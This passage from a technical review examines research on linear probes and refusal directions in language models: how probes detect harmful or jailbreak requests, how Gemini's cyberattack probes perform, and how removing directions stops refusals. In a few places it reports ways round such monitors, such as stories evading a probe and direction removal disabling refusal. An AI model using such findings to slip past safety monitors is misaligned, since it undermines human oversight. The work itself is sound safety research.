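These results are a serious problem for the 55 probes, each trained on only ten harmful prompts from one collection. Wang and colleagues' probes failed even though they were trained on far more. One would expect the drop to 0.65 on HarmBench and GSM8K if the 55 probes had partly learned the style of CategoricalHarmfulQA.

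### Why a bad probe doesn't show that the concept is missing

Wang and colleagues object to the probes, but their own results suggest that the models can recognize harm. When they asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, accuracy was at least 96.5% on every dataset. Llama 3.1 8B recognized 99.5% of the HarmBench requests as harmful, although the probes trained on its activations had flagged at most 29%.

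A probe can miss information that the model has because the training data rarely determine the probe's direction. As with the Minionese probes, there were more dimensions than prompts (at most 500 per dataset), so many directions could separate the training set, and the probe may learn one that reflects punctuation or grammar rather than harm.

Asking the model is also an imperfect test, because Wang and colleagues asked about the original datasets rather than the rewritten prompts, and a model that reacted to words like "bomb" could have scored well. But the models hadn't trained on these contrasts between datasets, so they can't have learned to tell the datasets apart by grammar, as a probe can.

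*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) combines the two approaches by asking the model about the task before reading its activations. Probes trained this way were more accurate, particularly with little training data or on new kinds of data. This suggests that some ordinary probes fail because the relevant information isn't yet easy to read from the model's activations.

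Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures also depend on a threshold, so they can drop sharply if a new dataset lowers all the scores, even if the ranking is preserved, as it was in the low-resource languages. Llorente-Saguer measured the ranking instead, using classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Across 12 models, the classifiers distinguished HarmBench requests from Alpaca prompts with an average AUROC of 0.961, without training on HarmBench. The task was easier than Wang and colleagues' because the harmful training prompts were instructions, which also made grammar less useful as a shortcut.

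### Prompts with the same alarming words

A probe that had learned only vocabulary should fail when harmful and harmless prompts contain the same words. Tsatsos (2026) tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* with XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" The probes read the activations of four base models, which had no refusal training. Tsatsos tested the probes only on types of prompt absent from their training data.

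The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. Probes can therefore detect more than alarming words, at least when they are trained on data like XSTest, where the words alone don't show whether a prompt is harmful.

The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, which the probes were not trained on. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca prompts. They had apparently learned to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

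Thresholds transferred especially badly. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A similar shift in scores could explain some of the near-zero accuracies that Wang and colleagues reported, although the probes also ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, as measured by AUROC.

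### Training on many datasets

A natural response is to train on more varied prompts, so that no single style predicts the label. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. These covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary requests and prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in material a model reads. Fomin trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out.

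In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when they came from different ones. They flagged 90.8% of AdvBench requests without having trained on AdvBench, but only 42.8% of HarmBench requests. Wang and colleagues' best results for the same model were 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench. The two studies used different layers, so the comparison is rough, but broader training seems to have helped a lot with AdvBench and much less with HarmBench.

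Reading the last token of the template instead of the request raised the share of HarmBench requests that were flagged to 65%. Cao and colleagues also found that the template token generalized better to new harmful requests but produced many more false alarms.

Even with this much variety, the probes partly learned to recognize datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so identifying the dataset often revealed whether a prompt was harmful. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Some directions therefore carried information about both harm and the source of the prompt, which makes the two hard to separate.

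New jailbreaks may be an easier test than new datasets, because a new jailbreak mainly changes how someone presents a request, and the kinds of harm can stay the same. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that linear probes for harmful intent worked almost perfectly, even on jailbreaks that weren't in the probes' training data.

### Probes for Gemini

The most practical test is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included attacks, ordinary user requests and harmless security questions that resembled attacks, in both single prompts and longer conversations. The test data differed in several ways. For example, some prompts were up to a million tokens long, with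 an attack placed before, after or within large amounts of code.

The simplest probe computes a linear score for every token and averages them. Another version uses a linear probe but takes a moving average over the tokens and keeps its highest value. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is nonlinear and scores short stretches of text, giving more weight to some tokens than others. They compared all three with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received a prompt asking it to classify the request:

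| Error | Linear probe, average | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

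Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because a few harmful tokens barely affect the average. If 50 tokens score 10 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as without the attack. Taking the highest moving average largely solves this, but it also flags three-quarters of harmless conversations about security. A probe can therefore fail on new data because of how it combines its scores, even when its direction still picks out the harmful tokens.

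The selected probe did about as well overall as asking Gemini, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since used this research to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues concluded that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to generalize widely. They also found that the selected probe still missed 42% of prompts rewritten as stories.

These results show that a carefully trained probe can be useful in practice. They are weaker evidence on whether harms share a direction, because every attack in the main experiments was a cyberattack. The data varied in length and format, but a detector built only for hacking could have done just as well.

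### Transfer between kinds of cases

Whether different harms share a direction depends on how well a probe trained on some kinds works on the others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this for three concepts in Gemma 3 27B: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the rest, using conversations written by language models and conversations from existing datasets:

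| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUROC on other kinds, existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply that follows instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The probes for harmful replies scored well above chance on kinds of harm they weren't trained on, but not nearly as well as an effective rank of 1 would suggest. For three of the four kinds, the evaluation data paired each prompt with both a harmful and a harmless reply, so recognizing the topic wouldn't help. This control makes the result more convincing than the similarity of the 55 probes, which could come from the prompts they shared.

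Probes also learned each kind easily by itself, typically making half of their total improvement after seven to eleven generated examples of the kind they were tested on. This is consistent with the language model representing harmful replies in a way that is partly general and partly specific to the type of conversation. But the kinds were sources such as moral dilemmas and refusals, not types of harm such as fraud and violence, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether types of harm share a direction.

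In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) looked directly for the general part. They found the few directions along which vectors for harmful and harmless personas varied most. The main directions clearly separated the two groups. Across ten evaluation datasets, probes restricted to these directions generalized better than probes given the full activations. Combining several harmful behaviours into one axis improved generalization further.

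One would expect this improvement if harmful behaviours share a low-dimensional representation. But a probe with fewer inputs also has fewer accidental patterns to learn, so part of the improvement could come from the restriction itself. A comparison with equally small sets of directions unrelated to harm would help separate the two effects.

High-stakes situations scored high in Checkervarty's experiment, so if Gemma has a broad category that covers many dangerous situations, it may be closer to "a lot is at stake" than to "harm". The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the high-stakes data had no matched pairs, and those probes could have relied on words that tend to appear in serious situations.

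## Several directions that each control refusal

Even if probes for 55 kinds of harm all point in nearly the same direction, that doesn't show how many directions change what a model does. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that control refusal in seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In every model they found regions of such directions, including some that were perpendicular to each other. They concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. If they are right, the simple-output reading is wrong, at least in its simplest form. But a model whose refusals depend on a single number could produce much of the same evidence.

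### Cones of directions

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from average activations. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for directions that had particular effects. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing the model's responses to harmless requests.

The requirement about harmless requests made the directions more precise. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference in means lowered the score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 55.8% to 47.8%, while removing a direction found by the search lowered it only to 51.4%. Across the models, the drop was on average about 40% smaller with the search than with the difference in means. So part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from other things that a difference in means picks up, which weakens the case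 that the refusal direction represents caution in general.

The researchers then looked for cones. Take N perpendicular directions of length one, b₁ to b_N. The cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

In two dimensions, the cone is the wedge between b₁ and b₂. The coefficients can't be negative because adding b₁ strengthens refusal, so subtracting it would weaken refusal. Every direction in the cone has to meet both requirements. This is harder than finding N separate directions that meet them, because a mixture of two working directions might fail.

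Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but the weakest directions became less effective at controlling refusal as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions were much less effective at five dimensions than at four. Most directions in the larger cones could still make a model refuse harmless requests, which was the easier requirement.

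Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest that longer activations leave more room for separate directions. Qwen 2.5 14B has 5,120 numbers per token, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model. Room alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because even 1,536 dimensions can hold 1,536 perpendicular directions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) similarly reports that, in the newer Qwen3 family, one direction no longer accounted for refusal in models with 8 billion parameters or more. However, Cheng and colleagues controlled refusal in Qwen 3 8B with a single vector, so the result may depend on the method.

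### A cone around one decision variable

A toy example shows how a cone can exist in a model with one decision variable. Let b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), and suppose that the model refuses exactly when the projection of the activation onto

w = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71)

is above 5. A direction of length one at an angle θ from b₁ is r = (cos θ, sin θ), and its projection onto w is

r · w = (cos θ + sin θ)/√2 = cos(θ − 45°)

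The dot product r · w is 1 when r is in the middle of the wedge and falls to its minimum, 0.71, at the two edges. Suppose a harmless request has activation (0, 0) and a harmful one has activation 8w. Adding 8r to the harmless activation raises its projection onto w to 8(r · w). Removing r from the harmful activation lowers its projection onto w from 8 to 8(1 − (r · w)²).

| Angle from b₁ | r · w | Harmless request after adding 8r | Harmful request after removing r |
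|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (edge) | 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 15° | 0.87 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 30° | 0.97 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| 45° (middle) | 1 | 8.0 | 0 |

The values repeat in reverse from 45° to 90°. Every direction in the wedge passes both tests, although b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and the model has only one decision variable.

The edges are the weakest part of this cone. If the researcher adds 6r instead of 8r, the middle direction still causes a refusal (6) but the edges don't (4.2). Wollschläger and colleagues also found that the edges of their cones tended to fail first.

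The same construction works in more dimensions, with w pointing equally along all N edges. Each edge then has a projection of 1/√N onto w:

| Dimensions of the cone | Effect of adding an edge direction, compared with adding w | Share of the projection that removing an edge direction takes away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 45% | 20% |

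Removing a direction loses its effect faster than adding one does. A model with one decision variable should therefore have larger cones for causing refusals than for stopping them, and the real models show this pattern.

The number of dimensions such a cone can have depends on how large a projection onto w is enough to change the model's behaviour. The squared projections of perpendicular directions onto w add up to at most 1, so at most 1/p² directions can have a projection of p or more. If a projection of 0.5 is enough, there can be four such directions, and if 0.2 is enough, there can be 25. A model that responds to smaller projections could therefore appear to have more mechanisms.

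Wollschläger and colleagues also found signs that different directions in Gemma 2 2B's cone work best on different prompts. A model with one decision variable can also produce this pattern. In the toy model, harmful requests with activations (8, 2) and (2, 8) both project to 7.1 onto w. Removing b₁ reduces the projections to 1.4 and 5.7, respectively, so the model answers the first request and still refuses the second. Removing b₂ instead makes the model answer the second and still refuse the first.

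Directions can also differ in ways that have no effect on the model. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the output is roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to the activation. If later layers ignore some vector v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ steer the model equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector.

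They also tested the idea on five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they compared a difference in means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either gave similar scores for the trait. This result is less convincing than the algebra, because two vectors that point partly in opposite directions shouldn't have the same effect if both steer strongly. Where the similarity was −0.54, perhaps neither vector changed the model much. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors are better evidence, because they had low cosine similarities and each still controlled refusal.

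### Cones in 18 languages

Ifebi and colleagues fitted five-dimensional cones to activations from the 18 languages in Minionese. For each direction they measured the margin, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first direction had a margin of 9.7 in English and an average of 5.3 in the other languages. The values were 6.1 and 3.8 in Aya Expanse 8B, and 2.8 and 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B. The other four directions had margins near or below zero outside English. Some were tied to particular languages. One in Aya had negative margins for Japanese and Korean, and one in Qwen was specific to Arabic. The researchers concluded that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional".

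However, they fitted these cones to stored activations without steering the models, so they measured how well each direction separates prompts, not whether it controls refusal. They also started the first direction at the English difference in means. If the margin is the gap between average projections, a direction perpendicular to that difference has an English margin of zero, so a steep fall in margin after the first direction is partly a result of the geometry. The low margins in other languages are more informative, because their differences in means could have pointed in other directions.

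### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

Removing b₁ leaves the projection onto b₂ unchanged at the layer where the removal happens, but it can change that projection at later layers, so perpendicular directions do not necessarily work separately. Suppose that an activation has components (4, 2) along b₁ and b₂, and that the next layer adds half of the first component to the second, giving (4, 4). If a researcher removes b₁ first, the activation becomes (0, 2) and the next layer adds nothing, so the projection onto b₂ ends up at 2 instead of 4.

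Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same effect in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means and measured how similar the model's activations were to each direction across its layers on 128 harmful requests. Removing either direction made activations in later layers less similar to the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions a and b pass it if, at every layer,

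cos(x, a) = cos(x without b, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x without a, b)

Here x is the normal activation at that layer, and "x without b" is the activation at the same layer when b is removed there and at all earlier layers. Removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears in the activations, either directly or indirectly.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction independent of the difference in means, then for another independent of both, and so on. They found several that affected refusal clearly more than random directions did, although later ones tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of these directions added up, though each direction after the fourth added less. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain. They took this as evidence that the independent directions act on different mechanisms.

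The test checks whether two directions affect each other, but not whether they both feed into something else. Suppose that an activation contains two numbers, a and b, and that a later layer computes

s = a + b

and refuses when s is above 5. A harmful request has a = 3 and b = 3, so s is 6. Removing a leaves b at 3 but lowers s to 3, and the model answers. Removing b does the same while leaving a at 3. With thousands of other numbers in the activation, removing one of them would barely change its length, so the cosine similarities would stay almost the same as well. The two directions pass the test, and their effects add up, since removing both lowers s to 0. Yet both act through s.

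To show that the mechanisms are separate, a researcher would have to trace each direction's effect to the output and find no shared step like s. This is especially important because the search enforced independence only in the first 90% of layers, as including the last layers restricted the model's output too much. Two directions could therefore be independent through most of the network and still affect a shared step just before the output.

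Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They generated the target refusals and the target answers to harmful requests with the original difference-in-means direction, so each new direction had to reproduce the old one's effects. The search could easily have missed a mechanism that makes a model warn the user or refer them elsewhere.

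### Effects that the model may not produce by itself

A search for directions with large effects may also find ones that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers copy part of an activation from one prompt to another. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first varies between prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 for every real prompt. Prompt A has the activation (4, 0) and prompt B has (0, 0).

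Copying either number alone from A to B does not change the output, but copying along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two, does. A and B differ by (4, 0), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2), so copying it changes B's activation to (2, 2). The second number is now 2, a value that no real prompt produces. The direction therefore has a real effect on the output, but through a pathway that is normally dormant.

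Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account. They compare the effect of copying one trained direction with that of copying the whole activation, which involves no training. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole activation changes the output by 1 and copying one direction changes it by 3, then copying the rest must change it by about −2. Training that rewards larger effects favours directions like this one, whose effect is partly cancelled by the rest of the activation.

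In a sentiment task with Qwen2.5 0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a single trained direction just before the output had three times the effect of the entire activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of the whole activation instead of maximizing the effect.

They did not study refusal, and Wollschläger and colleagues added and removed directions instead of copying them. But the search for refusal directions also favoured directions with a stronger effect on the target answers, so a strong effect isn't evidence that the model relies on the direction to the same degree. Wollschläger and colleagues have some evidence against a dormant pathway. They lowered the projection onto one of their independent directions by changing only the text of a prompt, so the direction responds to input. However, they optimised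 the text to do this, and the model may not use the direction in the same way on ordinary prompts.

### How safety training moves activations

Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring what safety training had changed, without searching for directions that produce refusals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to handle jailbreaks better, and compared its activations before and after training at the position where the answer begins. For each layer they fitted the formula

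activation after training ≈ W × (activation before training) + c

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and c would be zero. The researchers split W − I into perpendicular directions, ordered by size, and calculated its effective rank.

The effective rank depended on the layer and the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, it was 1 throughout the first ten layers at every threshold tested, peaked around layer 20, and returned to 1 at the last of the 32 layers. With direct preference optimisation, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that preference training led to more varied outputs.

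The paper's description of its training data supports this explanation. The paper introduces the supervised method as training the model to refuse, but according to its appendix, the model learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The last layer determines the first word of the answer, so training there mainly had to shift probability between two labels, which takes only one direction. The preference-trained model, by contrast, learned to write full refusals and helpful answers. An effective rank of 1 at the last layer is therefore weak evidence about refusals, and even weaker evidence about categories of harm.

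Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied the link between varied outputs and dimensions more directly in OLMo 2 1B. The measure was stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by the squared size along their largest direction. For the first tokens of the refusals in a training set, the formula reduces to

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

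The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 4 if there are four equally common openings. Labunets found that training on more varied openings was associated with a higher stable rank in the model's activations and with refusals that depended less on a single direction.

The number of dimensions changed with the wording of the refusals, which is good evidence for the simple-output reading. But this evidence comes from one small model and from activations just before the first word of the answer, where wording should matter most. Harmfulness could still have any number of dimensions in activations at the end of the request.

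### The dominant direction and the smaller ones

In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest direction of change predicted whether the trained model would refuse, about as accurately as a probe did. The probe was more accurate in early layers, but Pan and colleagues found that some of the 100 largest directions came close to its accuracy there, despite being almost perpendicular to the probe. They suggest that the probe combines several directions into one. The same selection among directions taken straight from the activations found none that predicted refusal, which is evidence against the best of the 100 having done well by luck.

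The researchers interpreted the directions by tracing the projections back to words in the prompt. At layer 14, the dominant direction responded mostly to the harmful subject of a request, such as "divisive ideologies". The second-largest direction responded to words like "fictional" and "hypothetical", and tended to lower the dominant direction's projection at layer 25. The fifth responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and tended to raise that projection. These descriptions rely heavily on one handwritten prompt, so the directions may also respond to other things.

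Firmer evidence for the sixth direction comes from removing it, which stopped the trained model from refusing one style of jailbreak but left its refusals of other styles intact. Every direction in a cone has to affect refusal in general, whereas this one affects it only in a particular kind of situation.

That kind of situation is a way of presenting a request rather than a kind of harm. This is unsurprising, because Pan and colleagues applied several styles of jailbreak to the same harmful requests, while the harmless prompts had no such framing. The model could learn to treat the framing itself as a sign of harm. If the training data had varied the harms instead, the smaller directions might have separated fraud from violence. The researchers expect more varied data to raise the effective rank.

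Suppressing most of the smaller directions while leaving the dominant one alone also made refusals less common. But the activations' projections onto the dominant direction moved away from those of harmless prompts, so the intervention may have pushed the model into an unusual state instead of undoing its training.

### What each method can count

The cones measure how many directions can push the output, but many directions can do this through a single decision variable. Representational independence rules out some indirect interactions between directions, so counting independent directions comes closer to counting mechanisms, but only tracing the directions to the output could show that they are separate. Pan and colleagues count the dimensions of what a model learned during one round of training. They acknowledge that this leaves out anything the model already represented, such as its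 ability to recognise toxic content, so their count could miss a general category of harm learned in earlier training.

Researchers have to compare different situations to count how many categories of them a model distinguishes. Suppose a model's defamation detector writes along b₁ and its fraud detector along b₂, and the model refuses when the sum is high enough. Removing b₁ would then affect only its refusals of defamation. If a single harm signal instead writes equally along both directions, removing b₁ would weaken both kinds of refusal. In either case, the model would have a cone between b₁ and b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues did not report the effects of their directions separately for each kind of harm, so their cones are consistent with either mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from different kinds of refusal and finds that their directions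 differ but have much the same effect when used for steering.

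## Eleven kinds of non-compliance and their shared effect

Chat models also decline harmless requests, such as transcribing a recording they can't hear, summarising a document the user didn't attach, or describing their own childhood. If the simple-output reading is right, these replies should share a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues tested this with eleven sets of prompts on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, an early Qwen chat model. Each set gave a different direction, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The researchers concluded that the directions all act as one control.

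### The eleven directions

Six of the sets contain requests that a model should decline for safety or policy reasons: unsafe requests from two general collections, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice. One set contains requests beyond the model's abilities, such as transcribing audio, and another contains questions that treat the model as human. A third contains incomplete requests, and a fourth contains questions with no definite answer. The last set comes from XSTest.

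For each set, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 of its prompts and 32 harmless ones, at a token just before the answer. In Gemma, the average cosine similarity between two of these directions is 0.55, but individual pairs vary widely:

| Pair of directions in Gemma | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Questions with no definite answer and unsupported tasks | 0.80 |
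| Help with crimes and incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| XSTest and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Directions from different prompts of the same kind had an average similarity of at least 0.97, so the choice of prompts within a set can't explain these gaps. Ten of the sets shared one pool of harmless prompts, which should make their directions more alike, as it did for the 55 probes. XSTest supplied its own harmless prompts, which may explain some of its low values.

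The paper labels the XSTest direction "over-refusal", but according to the appendix, the direction contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones. This makes it another direction for harmful requests, which fits its similarity of 0.72 with the direction for help with crimes.

### Steering below the ceiling

The researchers steered each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model would refuse half of each group. At the reported strength, all eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 88% of the harmless ones. These results are similar partly because they can't go much higher, and any vector that made the model refuse everything would get the same score.

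Weaker steering separates the directions. These are the shares of harmless prompts that Gemma refused:

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

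In an appendix, Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical behaviour is a limit that the directions reach only at high strength.

The directions could work at different speeds and still act through a single control, because a direction that only partly matches the control needs more strength to have the same effect, as in the toy cone. The better test is whether all the directions cause the same number of correct refusals for a given number of mistaken ones.

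Gemma passes this test, but the test is easy. Six directions made it refuse 65% to 71% of harmless prompts at some strength, and at those strengths it refused 95% to 100% of harmful ones. Even at the weakest strength, it refused at least 89% of harmful prompts, so the directions had little room to differ.

The researchers also built a set of Gemma directions from sparse-autoencoder features. At a middle strength, the directions for hate speech and for unsupported tasks both made the model refuse 56% of harmless prompts, but the hate-speech direction made it refuse 73% of harmful prompts, compared with 58% for the unsupported-task direction. With 100 prompts in each group, chance could account for some of this gap. If the gap is real, directions from harmful prompts are more selective, and a single control can't fully describe the directions' effects.

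Weak steering in Llama supports the same conclusion. At a strength of 1, Llama refused 30% to 34% of harmless prompts with each of the eleven directions, but its refusals of harmful prompts ranged from 46% with the incomplete-request direction to 60% with the crime direction. These figures may be unreliable because the table they come from is inconsistent. It lists the unsteered model's accuracy as 71%, but its refusal rates of 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for harmless ones imply 59%. Neither refusal rate matches the 50% that the paper gives as the starting point.

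### Why removal and steering disagree

For most of the eleven directions, removing that direction alone changed few refusals in Gemma and had mixed effects in the other two models. Removing a direction described as a mixture of all eleven sets had a broad effect in all three models.

A model with a single control would also produce this contrast, so it does not show that the mechanisms are separate. Extra strength can make up for a direction that only partly matches the control when steering, but not when removing the direction. This is why directions at the edges of the toy cone lost their effect faster under removal.

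The evidence for the mixed direction is also weaker than the main text suggests. The main table lists it as changing 70% to 87% of refusals. In the appendix, directions that draw equally on all eleven sets change only 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. The main table's figures match those for directions built from other selections of prompts, including one from a single dataset, so a broad effect doesn't require a mixture of different kinds of refusal.

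In a separate test, Gemma refused few harmful prompts after the researchers removed one direction for harmful requests. It still declined 34% to 45% of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing requests that it had declined before, so those replies must depend partly on something other than that direction.

Many of these kinds of non-compliance aren't refusals in the ordinary sense. When a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, one model asked what kind of food the friend liked. The automatic judge counted this as a refusal, but human annotators disagreed about whether it was one. There is little reason to expect a direction for clarifying questions to match one for "I cannot help with that", even if ordinary refusals have a simple output.

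### Steering the stated reason

The directions differ most clearly in the reasons the model gives for not complying. When a user asks how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for unsupported tasks replies that it is "just a text-based AI" without a body. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests makes it say that it doesn't understand the question, and steering along the direction for professional advice makes it add that it isn't a lawyer.

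The choice of direction affects the reasons a model gives, but the effect varies between models. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons given in response to 25 harmful prompts per direction. In Gemma, the directions for unsupported tasks and for questions that treat the model as human always produced answers about the model's abilities. Under the direction for questions that treat the model as human, safety was still the most common reason in Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%).

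The directions could still affect only the model's output, because a vector that makes the model more likely to say "As an AI" would lead to a different explanation from one that makes it more likely to say "It is illegal".

The directions might also reflect the topic of the prompts, so the researchers rewrote the prompts behind several of them to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the resulting direction raised the number of answers citing those abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Directions from three other rewrites raised the number of answers giving the intended reason by only 4 to 7, and directions from the remaining two did not raise it. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but most of their support comes from one of the six rewrites.

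### Shared features and specific ones

The researchers attribute the similar effects of different directions to a core of shared features. For each set of prompts, they ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma by how much more often each feature was active on prompts the model rightly declined than on harmless prompts it answered. They then compared the top 1,000 features across the sets.

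Different mixtures of the same features can give quite different directions. Suppose one kind of refusal activates two perpendicular features with strengths (4, 1) and another activates them with strengths (1, 4). Their directions have a cosine similarity of 8/17, or about 0.47, which is close to the average for the eleven sets.

The paper reports that between 878 and 893 features appear on all eleven lists, depending on the layer. That count can't be right, because some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features, and any feature on all eleven lists must be on both lists in every pair. Even these pairs overlap far more than chance would predict, since two random lists of this length would share about 61 features.

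The overlap may be too large to mean much. The lists for XSTest and incomplete requests share 849 features at the layer where their directions are almost perpendicular. If only a few hundred features separate the prompts, the rest of each list would be features that differ little or not at all between them. A program that breaks ties in a fixed order would add the same features to every list. The rankings also ignore how strongly each feature is active.

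GPT-4 named the leading features after reading the prompts that activated them most. Some features appeared across the datasets, including ones for harmful content and for knowledge that nobody could have. Others were specific to a topic or style, such as stock-market predictions or audio transcription.

GPT-4 labeled one shared feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime. The researchers infer that the feature's meaning depends on context. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was given only crime prompts in the second case, so it would have described a crime whatever the feature detects.

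### Refusals for lack of knowledge

The eleven sets differ in wording and format as well as in the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for wording and format with 213 groups of four matched prompts. In a typical group, one prompt asks for a fictional person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another asks for a real person's, which it shouldn't give. The other two prompts are controls, one for each request, that change the target to one the model can safely answer about.

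The researchers subtracted each control from its matching prompt and averaged the results, which gave one direction for lack of knowledge and one for safety. Across six versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest in each model. This is well above most of the comparable values in the eleven-set study, so some of the differences found in that study probably came from the prompts.

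Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This isn't separate evidence. For two directions of length one with cosine similarity c,

projection onto the halfway direction = √((1 + c) / 2)

A similarity of 0.75 gives 0.94, and even perpendicular directions give 0.71.

The similarity peaked between a quarter and halfway through the network and stayed high after that. If the two kinds of refusal shared only their wording, the peak would probably be closer to the output. But both controls replace a troublesome target with an ordinary one, so some of the shared direction could reflect that replacement rather than refusal.

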